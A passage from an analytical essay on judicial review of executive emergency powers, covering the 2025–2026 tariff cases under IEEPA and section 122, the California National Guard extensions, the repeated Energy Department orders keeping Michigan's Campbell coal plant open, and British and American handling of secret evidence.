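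For that argument to succeed, the government should have to identify what was close to failing. The 40% figure is weak evidence, partly because prices and the whole economy also rose over those years. The claim about supply chains is stronger, since a country that cannot make its own munitions or medicines is in danger if a war begins. That claim would support tariffs on those goods more easily than tariffs on toys and wine.

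Ending such an emergency is a more awkward problem. Trump's order said that the tariffs would last until he determined that the underlying conditions were "satisfied, resolved, or mitigated", but it set no target for the deficit or for manufacturing. Economists disagree about whether tariffs reduce a country's overall trade deficit at all, and the emergency could continue either way. A rising deficit would make the emergency look worse, while if the deficit fell, the government could credit the tariffs and keep them, which is the deterrence argument that Roberts distrusted in *Shelby County*.

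### The Court of International Trade

V.O.S. Selections, a wine importer, and four other small businesses sued in the Court of International Trade, a federal court in New York that handles tariff disputes. Twelve states brought a similar case. The government argued that whether an emergency existed and whether the tariffs dealt with it were political questions.

On May 28, 2025, the three judges ruled against both sets of tariffs. They rejected the government's argument that courts should stay out, because Congress had written limits into IEEPA and courts can enforce limits in a statute. But they did not find that either threat was unreal or ordinary. They held the worldwide tariffs unlawful because Congress could not have meant to give the President unlimited power over tariffs, and because it had already addressed trade deficits in section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974.

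The judges ruled against the drug tariffs because they did not "deal with" drugs. The judges wrote that a dam deals with flooding by holding back a river, but a tariff on lawful goods does not hold back fentanyl. It pressures a foreign government, which may then act against drugs. This part of the ruling came closest to examining an emergency, since the judges had to compare the measure with the danger, but they relied on the President's order for their account of that danger. The government could reply that pressure is a normal way to deal with a foreign threat, and that economic sanctions work similarly.

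An article in Just Security criticized the ruling, noting that IEEPA is very broadly worded and that an appeals court had upheld Nixon's surcharge under the same words about regulating imports. The day after the ruling, a federal judge in Washington ruled for Learning Resources, an educational toy company, and another small business. He concluded that IEEPA did not authorize any tariffs, so he did not need to decide whether these tariffs dealt with a real threat.

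### The Federal Circuit

The government appealed the trade court's ruling to the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for tariff cases. It argued that the President's findings were matters for him and Congress, and that section 122 was irrelevant because trade deficits are "conceptually distinct" from balance-of-payments deficits. Opportimes' *CIT Panel Rules Against Section 122 Tariffs* later cited this statement, which became embarrassing in 2026.

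On August 29, 2025, the full court ruled against the tariffs by seven votes to four. The majority held that the power to regulate imports did not cover tariffs "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". Four of the seven also said that IEEPA authorizes no tariffs at all. The challengers still argued that a longstanding deficit is not unusual, but the majority did not need to decide this because it had found that the tariffs exceeded the statute. The lower courts put their rulings on hold, so importers continued to pay the tariffs.

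The majority objected to the tariffs' unlimited duration, whereas *Yoshida* had approved a surcharge that lasted less than five months. A court can treat the lack of an end date as a reason to doubt that Congress authorized a measure, without deciding when the emergency will end. But this objection applies equally however long the measure has been in force.

### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not let a President impose tariffs. By then the dispute was mainly about the phrase "regulate ... importation". Roberts reasoned that tariffs are taxes, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that the government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. IEEPA also lets a President regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. He gave *Yoshida*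 little weight because a single, deliberately narrow ruling by a specialized court could not have settled what the phrase meant when Congress reused it in 1977.

The government told the justices that courts could not review the President's declaration of an emergency. The Court did not rule on this argument. "We claim no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs", Roberts wrote, and he described the Court's task as deciding only whether the power to regulate imports includes the power to impose tariffs.

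The government's claim may still have hurt its case. In a part of his opinion that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined, Roberts applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to speak clearly when it grants a power of great importance. He pointed out that on the government's reading, a President could impose unlimited tariffs by declaring an emergency, and no court could review the declaration and Congress could end it only with a veto-proof majority. He mentioned the Iranian emergency and quoted Justice Robert Jackson's warning in the Steel Seizure Case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". If courts will not check whether an emergency exists, they have more reason to read emergency powers narrowly.

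This reasoning is persuasive, but only three justices supported it, so it is not binding. Justice Elena Kagan, with two others, reached the same result from the statute's ordinary meaning and saw no need for the doctrine. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with two others, thought that taxing imports is a traditional way of regulating them, and that Congress would have known about *Yoshida* in 1977. He has a point about *Yoshida*, since a House report on IEEPA discussed the use of the older Act. But Roberts answered that the report criticized presidents for stretching the Act, which makes it weak evidence that Congress approved of what they had done.

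Nothing in the ruling shows that the justices had the private doubts about the emergency that Glass suspects judges sometimes have. Kagan's reading of "regulate" would have been the same if the deficit had clearly been a crisis.

### The replacement tariffs under section 122

On the day of the ruling, Trump signed a new proclamation imposing a 10% tariff on most imports from February 24. Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026) explains that he acted under section 122, which allows a surcharge of up to 15% for no more than 150 days unless Congress extends it. A President may use this power when "fundamental international payments problems" require it, including "to deal with large and serious United States balance-of-payments deficits". No President had used it for tariffs before.

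The statute thus sets a factual condition, and unlike IEEPA it expressly authorizes a President to tax imports. A challenger could no longer win by showing that the power did not exist. According to the Cato Institute, which supported the challengers in court, the proclamation's reasons included the $1.2 trillion goods deficit and the balance on primary income, which had turned negative in 2024 after decades of surplus. Jeffrey Schwab, a lawyer for two importers, answered that "The United States has a trade deficit, not a balance-of-payments deficit" (Talking Points Memo, *Court Permanently Blocks Trump's Newest Tariffs, Orders More Tariff Refunds*).

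On May 7, 2026, the US Court of International Trade ruled for the importers by two votes to one in *Oregon v. United States* (2026). The majority held that Congress in 1974 understood balance-of-payments deficits as shortfalls on three measures: liquidity, official settlements and the basic balance. These measures came from a time of fixed exchange rates, when a deficit could drain a country's reserves. The proclamation relied on other figures. The Volokh Conspiracy's *US Court of International Trade Rules Against Trump's Section 122 Tariffs* (2026) quotes the majority's main concern about the government's more flexible reading, which was that a President free to choose any part of the accounts would almost always find a deficit.

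The text offers some support for the majority. Elsewhere in section 122, Congress called American trade surpluses "balance-of-trade surpluses" and told officials to measure them from Census Bureau figures, so it evidently knew how to refer to the trade balance when it meant that.

According to Mondaq's *Court Of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* (2026), the judges accepted every factual statement in the proclamation as true. They decided what the condition meant and found that the facts the President had stated did not meet it, without calculating any deficit or asking whether one was large and serious. Judge Southwick had taken the same approach to the Alien Enemies Act. The law firm Thompson Coburn was therefore only partly right to describe the ruling, unlike those on IEEPA, as an examination of the substantive basis for the President's decision.

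The states had gone further, arguing that deficits of this kind cannot occur now that exchange rates float. If so, the condition ended with the old monetary system, and section 122 can no longer support tariffs on that ground. Steptoe's *Trade Court Holds the Administration's Section 122 Tariffs to Be Unlawful* reports that the majority did not go that far, saying that even if such deficits were now unlikely, a President could still act on other grounds in the statute, such as to prevent a sharp fall in the dollar.

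The ruling protected only Washington State and the two importers, Burlap and Barrel and Basic Fun. The other 23 states had no standing because they had not shown that they imported goods and paid the tariff themselves. The government appealed the next day, and on June 11 the Federal Circuit let it continue collecting the tariff from all three. In *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2026), the judges said the government was likely to win because the history of the 1974 law suggested that Congress had left "balance-of-payments deficits" undefined to give presidents some choice of method. They did not interpret the term themselves and left the final decision to another panel.

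The government had asked for a reading that would allow any "economically reasonable methodology". A court could still review the method, since economists could say whether it was reasonable. But a President could choose among reasonable methods after seeing which one showed a deficit, as Kingston's council chose the vacancy rate that kept its emergency in force.

Both sides had also changed position. The importers pointed out that the government had earlier distinguished trade deficits from balance-of-payments deficits. The government could reply that a different panel of the trade court had said in 2025 that section 122 was the law for tariffs against a trade deficit. The President had then used section 122, as that panel suggested, and lost the case.

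No court has yet decided as a matter of fact whether the United States had the payments problems that section 122 requires. The trade court ruled 72 days after the tariffs began, and the stay came six weeks before they were due to expire on July 24. ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026) noted that the case could go to the Supreme Court. If it does, the justices will rule on refunds for a surcharge that Congress designed to be temporary.

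### Is it safer to rule on the power than on the facts?

Courts have good reason to decide what a President may do in an emergency without deciding whether the emergency still exists. Judges know how to interpret statutes, and the ruling in *Learning Resources* did not depend on economists or secret reports, so worse trade figures later could not make it wrong. If the justices misread IEEPA, Congress can pass a law that allows emergency tariffs, whereas a court that wrongly rules that a danger has passed may do harm before anyone can correct it. Justices who usually disagree could also support the result, including two Trump appointees.

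But a ruling on what a statute authorizes is poorly suited to ending an emergency. Whether IEEPA allows tariffs does not depend on how long an emergency has lasted or whether the danger has passed. The ruling also prevents a President from using IEEPA tariffs against a sudden and undoubted threat from abroad. And when a statute clearly authorizes a measure, the court may have nothing to decide. IEEPA still lets a President "prohibit" imports, so he may be able to ban goods that he cannot tax, based on an emergency that no judge has examined. The Supreme Court expressly declined to define the limits of his power to regulate imports.

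After losing in court, the government can also turn to another statute to impose tariffs, as it did within hours in February 2026. The ruling still left Trump with less power than before, because Section 122 has a lower maximum rate, a time limit and a condition that importers could dispute in court. A ruling has this effect only if the other available statutes are narrower than the one the court ruled out.

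The trade court's approach to section 122 goes further, because a judge who interprets the condition for using a power can accept the government's account of the facts and still find that the condition isn't met. She doesn't have to choose between rival economists. The weakness is that the government writes the account. A proclamation that cited the right measures of the balance of payments might have survived, and the judges would then have had to decide whether to check the figures.

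The 150-day limit requires less of a court than any of this. It works like the fixed date that Frankfurter recommended in *Ludecke*. But section 122 does not expressly address whether a President may let one surcharge expire and proclaim another the next day for the same reasons. If he did, a court would have to decide whether the second proclamation was a new response or a forbidden extension of the first, and it might have to examine what had changed in between.

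## Renewed orders in 2025 and 2026: the National Guard and coal-fired power plants

American courts recently ruled against the government in two disputes over emergency orders that it kept extending. In June 2025 President Trump took control of California's National Guard during protests in Los Angeles, and he kept some of the troops for months after the protests had faded. Two weeks earlier, his Energy Department had ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open for 90 days, past its planned closure. By November 2026 the department had issued seven such orders in a row. The judge in California found that keeping the troops was no longer justified, and the judges in the power plant case held that the department had never identified an emergency.

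### Calling up the Guard

The National Guard consists mainly of part-time soldiers whom state governors normally command. Section 12406 of the federal military code lets a President call them into federal service if there is a foreign invasion or the danger of one, if there is a rebellion or the danger of one, or if he "is unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". He may call up as many troops as he considers necessary to deal with the situation.

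Immigration raids in Los Angeles set off protests in June 2025, some violent. Trump called up more than 4,000 California Guard troops without the agreement of Governor Gavin Newsom, who sued. Charles Breyer, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, ordered the government to return control of the troops to Newsom, but an appeals court put his order on hold.

The government argued that no court could review the President's decision. It relied on *Martin v. Mott*, an 1827 militia case in which Justice Story had called such a decision conclusive. On June 19, 2025, three Ninth Circuit judges rejected that argument in *Newsom v. Trump*, but they read *Martin* as requiring them to be highly deferential. They asked only whether the President had plausibly assessed the facts and the law, within a "range of honest judgment". Protesters had thrown objects at federal officers and damaged a federal building,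 and the judges thought this probably met the third condition.

Story's two main reasons for deference in *Martin* were that soldiers must obey at once and that a President may be acting on information he cannot reveal. The first reason had some force in June, when the unrest was only days old, but it was no longer persuasive by autumn. The second had little force even in June, because television crews were filming the protests.

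### The claim that no court could review an extension

On August 5 the government extended its control of 300 of the troops for 90 days, and on October 16 it extended that control again, to February 2, 2026. California challenged both orders. The Ninth Circuit had made clear that its review of the June call-up did not cover the August order, so Breyer could consider the extensions separately.

The government's lawyers argued that once a President has lawfully called up the Guard, all later extensions are "utterly unreviewable, forever". The statute partly supports this claim because it specifies when a President may call up troops but not when he must send them home. Bhagwati relied on a similar gap in the Indian Constitution to conclude that an emergency does not lapse when the danger passes.

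Breyer called the claim "shocking" and rejected it on December 10. The government had already conceded that courts could review an order calling troops into federal service, and he pointed out that both extension orders used the same words. He added that the government's argument would let a President use one week of rioting to acquire a permanent police force of state troops. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Can’t Deploy National Guard in Los Angeles, Judge Says* (2025) quotes him calling this a "blank check". The wording of the statute also supports him. It lets a President call up the troops he considers necessary to execute the laws, which suggests that the power depends on the need for them.

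Breyer found no evidence that anyone was impeding the execution of federal law "in any way—let alone significantly", according to California Insider's *Judge Halts Trump’s Deployment of National Guard in Los Angeles*. The government's own briefs made this finding easier by saying that the mission had succeeded and that conditions in the city had improved, News From The States reported. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Trump’s LA troops deployment for third time after getting overruled* reported that the government had also sent California troops to other states, which suggests that Los Angeles did not urgently need them.

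The government could have used Ginsburg's umbrella analogy to argue that the streets were quiet because the troops were there. But it had already cut the force from more than 4,000 in June to several hundred by late October, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Orders Trump to End National Guard Troop Deployment in LA* (2025). A staged withdrawal shows what happens when most of the troops are gone, and Breyer still saw no sign of obstruction in December. The remaining 300 troops might have been deterring violence that 4,000 had deterred before, but the government would have needed evidence of that.

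### How the troops went home

Breyer's ruling was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. On December 12 the Ninth Circuit let his ban on deploying the troops in Los Angeles take effect but paused the part that returned them to Newsom's command.

On December 23, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the Guard in Chicago while the lawsuit continued. The majority thought that "regular forces" probably meant the United States military, not civilian officers such as immigration agents. On that reading, a President can use the third condition only where the military could lawfully enforce the law. Federal law usually forbids soldiers from doing this, and the government had not shown that an exception applied in Illinois. Three justices dissented.

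A week later the government stopped asking to keep command of the California troops during its appeal, and on December 31 the Ninth Circuit lifted its pause. California's attorney general called this a "capitulation", according to Bloomberg Law's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom’s Control* (2025).

Under the Supreme Court's reading, the original call-up in June would probably have been unlawful too, so courts had no reason to ask when the danger had passed. Breyer's ruling is the clearest finding in these cases that the facts behind an emergency measure had changed, but the troops went home before any appeals court decided whether he was right about that or about his power to review extensions. The government had also avoided a higher court's ruling in the Alien Enemies Act case by deporting the detainees under another law.

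### Seven orders for one coal plant

The J.H. Campbell plant, near Lake Michigan, was due to close on May 31, 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years planning the closure and lining up other sources of power. Michigan's regulators had approved the plan, as had the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across 15 states. Eight days before the closing date, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered that the plant remain available.

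He used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress passed in 1935 with the power shortages of the First World War in mind. The section lets the department order a plant to run during a war, or when the Secretary "determines that an emergency exists" because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or generating plants, "or other causes". An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the department can renew it any number of times.

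From 1977 to 2024 the department issued 21 such orders, each in response to a short-term crisis such as a hurricane or a heatwave, according to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. The department issued 61 in the next two years. Seven power stations, most of them burning coal, have had to stay open past their retirement dates. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes this as using powers designed for war and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from closing old coal plants.

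Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups sued, while Consumers Energy joined the case mainly to protect its right to recover its costs from customers. By the company's account, those costs came to $259 million by the end of June 2026, after subtracting the $239 million the plant had earned by selling power. That is about $650,000 a day, close to the critics' figure of more than $600,000. Customers in eleven states may have to pay these costs, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*. The total had passed $300 million by November, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026).

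### The forecasts on each side

Both sides relied on forecasts by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. The government stressed that NERC had put the MISO region at "elevated risk" in the summer of 2025, while the challengers stressed that NERC also found in the same report "adequate anticipated resources" for normal peak demand. Both findings can be true because a region can have enough power for an ordinary hot day and still run short in an extreme heatwave or when its wind turbines produce little.

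The department also cited the results of MISO's capacity auction, in which utilities secure power for the coming year, but acknowledged that MISO had bought enough for the summer. When the challengers asked for reconsideration, the department added a longer-term forecast that most regions would "face unacceptable reliability risks within five years".

Data centres are the main reason to take that longer forecast seriously. The government argued from the start that the country needed more electricity for them. *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (The Vanguard USA) reports that NERC now expects peak summer demand in the United States to grow by 224 gigawatts in ten years, mostly because of new data centres. That is almost 70% more growth than NERC had forecast a year earlier. The increase supports the government's worry, but a forecast that changes so much in one year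 is a weak basis for deciding how much a particular plant matters. NERC saw no high-risk regions in the summer of 2026, though *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reported that analysts considered this a reprieve and expected data-centre demand to strain the grid again by 2030.

At the hearing in May 2026, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what limited the Secretary's power to act on a shortage he foresaw. The government's lawyer answered that an order needed "substantial evidence commensurate with the scope of the order", Inside Climate News reported. That standard would let a court check the evidence, but it would not define how likely or how soon a shortage must be to count as an emergency.

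### What the D.C. Circuit decided

The D.C. Circuit decided *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) on September 11. Writing for all three judges on the panel, Pillard held that section 202(c) applies when the department identifies a risk of substantial harm from a lack of electricity, and that risk calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states.

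An emergency can exist even when the harm is years away, if someone has to act now and the usual institutions will not. Pillard's example was a deteriorating nuclear plant that would cause a serious outage in three years unless someone acted now. If the department had reason to think the state would not act in time, that could be an emergency today.

The Campbell order failed this test. The department had shown "the mere possibility of an electricity supply shortfall", without saying how severe or likely it was, or when and where it might happen. The five-year forecast was even further from an emergency, because states and grid operators ordinarily plan for such risks. Pillard also warned that forcing old plants to stay open lowers the price of capacity and discourages companies from building new plants, so the orders could worsen the shortage they were meant to prevent.

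The government's best reply is that closing a plant is hard to undo. If a shortage is coming in 2030 and the plant closes in 2025, then 2025 may be the last chance to act. But the government would need evidence that the replacements would fall short, and both Michigan's regulators and MISO had concluded that they would be enough. The department also undercut its case by writing in its renewals that the emergency conditions were "likely to continue in subsequent years", which sounds more like a planning problem than an emergency.

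Pillard's requirement that the states be unable or unwilling to act is more open to challenge than her requirement of urgency. It is not in the text of the section, and she inferred it from the rest of the Act and from the long history of state control over power plants. In October the government asked the court to reconsider, objecting that the ruling made the department defer to the states. Even without that requirement, though, the department would have trouble showing that the need was urgent if it could not say in its order how likely a shortage was.

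### Judging law, facts and predictions

Until 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, under a rule named after the 1984 *Chevron* case. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Court said that the Administrative Procedure Act still requires them to review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially. The Federal Power Act likewise makes findings of fact conclusive if substantial evidence supports them.

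In the Campbell case, the judges decided what "emergency" meant and largely left the department to assess the chance of a blackout in Michigan. They held that the risk the department described did not fit the definition, without estimating that risk themselves. The trade court had taken the same approach to Trump's balance-of-payments tariffs that May.

The department might have lost even without *Loper Bright*. Under *Chevron*, it could have argued that "emergency" is ambiguous and that its reading was reasonable. But its own regulations define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply" of electricity, and when it adopted them in 1981 it said that emergency orders were no substitute for prudent planning by utilities, as Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026) points out. It would have struggled to explain why a closure planned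 years in advance was unexpected.

If an order clearly meets the definition, a court has to review the prediction itself, and the leading case favours the agency. *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) concerned a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that told licensing boards to assume a permanent store for nuclear waste would leak nothing harmful, although nobody had yet built one. The Supreme Court upheld the rule without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", and that a court reviewing this kind of finding must generally be "at its most deferential".

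The government would quote that passage to defend almost any technical forecast, but O'Connor gave other reasons too. The commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, and it used the assumption for a limited purpose, alongside other estimates that were deliberately cautious. She was also describing predictions within the agency's special expertise. The Energy Department has no regular role in planning how much generating capacity a region needs. NERC and MISO do that work, and Wright departed from their conclusion that summer supplies were adequate. A court that defers to expertise would have had reason to prefer their conclusion to his. LeClercq made a similar point about health agencies in the pandemic.

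### Quiet streets and rare blackouts

Breyer had an easier question than Pillard would have faced if she had reviewed the forecast, because the condition in his case concerned the present. Congress allowed the President to act on the danger of an invasion or a rebellion, but the third condition requires that he be unable to execute the laws now. Federal officers can testify if crowds are blocking them, and months without such reports are good evidence that the problem has ended.

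A court can learn much less from a summer without a blackout. American grid planners commonly aim for a system that runs short of power on no more than one day in ten years. If Campbell had closed, one engineer might have put the yearly chance of a shortage at one in ten and another at one in five. A year without a shortage would have a probability of 90% under the first estimate and 80% under the second, so it would favour the first by only nine to eight. It would take about twenty such years in a row to favour the first estimate by ten to one. By then the power stations, the weather and electricity demand would have changed, and both estimates would be out of date.

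Campbell has stayed open, so nobody has seen how the grid would cope without it. Wright says that keeping such coal plants available has "prevented blackouts and likely saved lives", while the environmental groups say there is no evidence that Campbell was ever needed to avoid an emergency. Engineers can test these claims better than they can test a forecast. They could subtract Campbell's output from the hours last winter when power supplies were tightest and check whether the region would still have had enough. A court could ask for that calculation before accepting a renewal that relied on the plant's record. There was less doubt of this kind at the start of California's 2001 power crisis, because the blackouts had already happened.

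A judge can also check a forecast without making a rival one, by asking whether the department gave a probability, quoted its sources fairly and explained its disagreement with the grid operator, and how its earlier warnings turned out. Pillard listed four things the Campbell order lacked: severity, timing, location and likelihood. But a government that hires competent modellers could supply all four, and a court would then find it very hard to say that a risk of one in five was acceptable and that the emergency was over.

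### Orders that expire before the ruling

The D.C. Circuit ruled almost 16 months after the department issued the first 90-day order, and by then the plant was running under its sixth. Challengers had to ask the department to reconsider each order before going to court. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), which defended the August 2025 renewal, came out the following January, two months after that renewal had expired. Here the 90-day limit mostly gave challengers a new order to fight every three months, although such a limit should force officials to look at the facts again.

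The judges vacated the first order, noting that this would disrupt nothing because the order was no longer in force. In mid-November the department issued a seventh order, citing a federal report on that January's Arctic storm as evidence that the emergency continued. CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* called this defiance. Strictly speaking, the court had set aside only the first order, and the government's request for a rehearing was still pending. But if the department had accepted the court's definition, it would have had to explain why Michigan and MISO could not handle the coming winter themselves.

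On December 4 the court refused to rehear the case (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). The government has until early March 2027 to ask the Supreme Court to hear it. The department may have to decide whether to issue an eighth order before that deadline, because the seventh expires on February 12.

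## How courts handle secret evidence about a threat

The forecasts in the coal plant case were public, so Michigan's lawyers could read and dispute them. But a government that warns of terrorists or a hostile state often says it cannot reveal its best evidence. In *Martin v. Mott*, Justice Story treated the need for secrecy as a reason to leave the decision to the President. Modern courts have also used closed evidence, which the judge sees but the opposing party does not. Sometimes they exclude the secret material or decide the case without it.

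### The Belmarsh detainees

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the British government wanted to detain foreign terrorism suspects it could not prosecute or deport. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 1996 that a state may not send anyone to a country where they face a real risk of torture, and British law allowed the government to detain people before deportation only for the time reasonably needed to deport them. In November 2001 the government therefore derogated from the right to liberty, claiming a public emergency that threatened the life of the nation. The next month, Parliament let the Home Secretary indefinitely detain, without trial, any foreigner he reasonably suspected of being a terrorist and believed to be a risk to national security.

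Detainees could appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a tribunal that can hear secret evidence. SIAC also had to hear any challenge to the derogation. It read the government's secret evidence as well as the public evidence, and in July 2002 it accepted that there was an emergency.

Nine detainees brought *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004) to the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court. It is known as the Belmarsh case, after the London prison where the government held many of them. The detainees argued that no attack was imminent. A minister had told Parliament that no intelligence pointed to a specific threat against Britain. They also argued that an emergency must be temporary, but officials would not suggest when this one might end, and that none of the other 44 countries in the Council of Europe had derogated. The Attorney General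 replied that al-Qaeda could strike without warning and that a government need not wait for a disaster. He also cited *Marshall*, the European Court's ruling on the long emergency in Northern Ireland.

Lord Bingham noted that the Attorney General had "expressly declined" to ask the Law Lords to read the closed evidence. The Court of Appeal had not read it either. A parliamentary committee on human rights had complained that the Home Secretary showed it no evidence of an emergency. Apparently the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC) was the only body considering whether an emergency existed that had seen the closed evidence.

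Bingham inferred that the closed evidence strengthened the public evidence but did not change its essential character. His inference was reasonable, since a government with dramatic proof would probably want the highest court to see it, but he couldn't check it. He also said the inference didn't matter, because SIAC could have reached its conclusion on the open evidence alone.

### Why the emergency survived and the detention power did not

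Bingham accepted the emergency "not without misgiving". The European Court had once upheld an Irish derogation over much less serious violence, and he thought the government's view deserved great weight because it had to predict what people around the world might do, which he called a "pre-eminently political judgment". He added that a prediction is not unreasonable merely because the predicted event never happens. He was right, but this makes an emergency based on such a prediction hard to disprove.

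Bingham was much stricter about the detention power, which the treaty allowed only if the situation strictly required it. The government admitted that some British citizens posed the same kind of threat, but it did not detain them. A foreign detainee could also go free if he agreed to leave the country, and one of the nine had gone to France. Bingham could not see why a dangerous terrorist would stop being dangerous there. SIAC had also used a milder alternative when it released one detainee on bail with an electronic tag, confinement to his home and no mobile phone or computer.

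Bingham did not need secret evidence for this reasoning because he compared the government's public statements about the danger with its public response. Seven of the nine Law Lords accepted that there was an emergency, some with doubts, but found the detention power unlawful. Lord Walker would have upheld it.

Lord Hoffmann was the only judge to deny that there was an emergency. He accepted that there was credible evidence of terrorist plots, although he had not seen the secret material and mentioned public scepticism about intelligence after the failure to find Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. But he thought that a threat to the life of the nation meant a threat to its institutions or its survival as a community, such as Nazi Germany had posed. In his view, al-Qaeda could kill many people but could not threaten the nation in that way, and indefinite detention without trial was a greater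 danger to the nation's values.

Like Judge Pillard in the coal plant case, Hoffmann accepted the government's facts but held that they did not meet the legal condition. A court can rule this way without seeing secret evidence only if the condition is demanding enough. The European precedents set a lower threshold than he did, so his colleagues had good reason not to follow him.

The Law Lords quashed the derogation order and declared the detention power incompatible with the treaty. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so the remaining detainees stayed in custody until March 2005, when Parliament replaced the power with control orders. These could restrict the movements and contacts of both British and foreign suspects.

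In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights reached much the same result as the Law Lords. The judges accepted that there was an emergency and said the court's earlier cases had never required an emergency to be temporary, though its length could affect whether a measure was still proportionate. They took into account the London bombings of July 2005, which happened after the Law Lords had ruled. The bombings support the government's prediction of an attack. They also support Bingham's criticism of the detention power, because three of the four bombers were born in Britain and the government could not have used the power to detain them.

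### How a special advocate works

When SIAC hears closed evidence, a special advocate represents the excluded person's interests. This is an independent barrister with security clearance, and the procedure usually works as follows:

1. The government divides its evidence into an open part, which the person receives, and a closed part.
2. The Attorney General appoints the special advocate, who can talk freely with the person and his own lawyers before reading the closed part.
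3. The advocate reads the closed evidence. From then on he may not discuss the case with the person unless the court allows it, although the person's lawyers can still write to him.
4. The advocate argues that the government should disclose more, or at least provide a summary. If the court agrees, the government can disclose the material or stop relying on it.
5. At a closed hearing, the advocate questions the government's witnesses and challenges the rest of the secret evidence.
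6. The court gives an open judgment and, where necessary, a closed one that the person cannot read.

Suppose a man is accused in closed evidence of meeting a bomb maker in Kabul on July 4, when he was actually in hospital in Leeds. He could easily prove this if he knew the date, but nobody can tell him, and the advocate who knows the date doesn't know about his alibi.

Most of Britain's special advocates called the procedure inherently unfair in 2011, when the government proposed to extend it to ordinary civil cases. They could ask a judge for permission to speak to the person, but rarely did because the government would see the request and might learn their tactics from it. They also complained that they could not, in practice, call their own expert witnesses and that the government often disclosed material late.

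Ministers replied that special advocates had often been effective. They said that without closed hearings, a court might have to decide a case without the most important evidence or be unable to try it at all. They also argued that even a careful question to the excluded person could reveal what the intelligence services knew. Parliament extended the procedure in 2013.

The government was right that an unrestricted conversation could expose a source, but that risk does not resolve the complaint about experts, which matters most in a dispute over whether an emergency continues. A detainee is unlikely to know whether al-Qaeda can still attack Britain, even though he may know where he was on July 4, so an advocate challenging an intelligence forecast needs a cleared analyst who doesn't work for the government.

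In the 2009 case, the European Court held that a detainee must learn enough about the allegations to give his special advocate useful instructions, and that four of the detainees had not learned enough. A few months later, the House of Lords applied this rule to control orders in the case of a man known as AF. The Home Secretary then withdrew the orders against AF and another man rather than tell them more. Silber, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF*, held that the orders should be quashed with effect from the date they were made.

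A duty to disclose secret evidence can end a measure against one person without a finding that he is harmless. The duty would be harder to apply to an emergency as a whole, because the government might have to choose between revealing its sources and giving up every power that depended on the emergency.

### American judges and state secrets

American judges can read secret documents in private, without showing them to the other side. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Trump used for his first tariffs of 2025, expressly allows the government to submit classified information to a court in this way. There is usually no special advocate, so the judge has to find weaknesses in the evidence without help from an opponent who has read it.

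The government can also use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case altogether. The Supreme Court set out the modern form of this privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence. They asked for the Air Force's accident report, but the Air Force refused, saying that releasing it would harm national security. It would not let even the trial judge read the report in private. The judge ruled for the widows.

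The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the head of the department must claim the privilege personally and that the judge must decide whether the claim is justified. But if the circumstances show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, the judge should not insist on reading the document, even in private. A litigant's need for the evidence affects how closely the judge examines the claim, but no amount of need can defeat the privilege once the judge accepts that military secrets are at stake. The widows settled for less than the trial judge had awarded.

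In 2000 Judith Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found the declassified report. It described an engine fire, crew mistakes and a failure to install heat shields that the Air Force had ordered for the engines. It contained no details of how the secret equipment worked. The families went back to court, claiming that the government had deceived the justices. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might have wanted to protect information about the bomber itself, which was still in use in 1948.

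That explanation is possible, but a judge who had read the report could have asked the government for it in 1950 and considered whether to give the widows the pages about the heat shields. Instead, nobody outside the government could test the claim for about half a century.

In Britain, closed evidence still counts in the decision, so it can help the government defeat a challenge to an emergency. In the United States, evidence withheld under the state secrets privilege usually counts for neither side, and the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. A challenger who must prove that the danger has passed will probably lose without access to the government's files. If the government must prove that the danger continues, it might have to disclose the secret or lose its emergency powers. Courts can also dismiss a case if they think it cannot proceed without exposing secrets, which again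 favours the government.

### *TikTok v. Garland*

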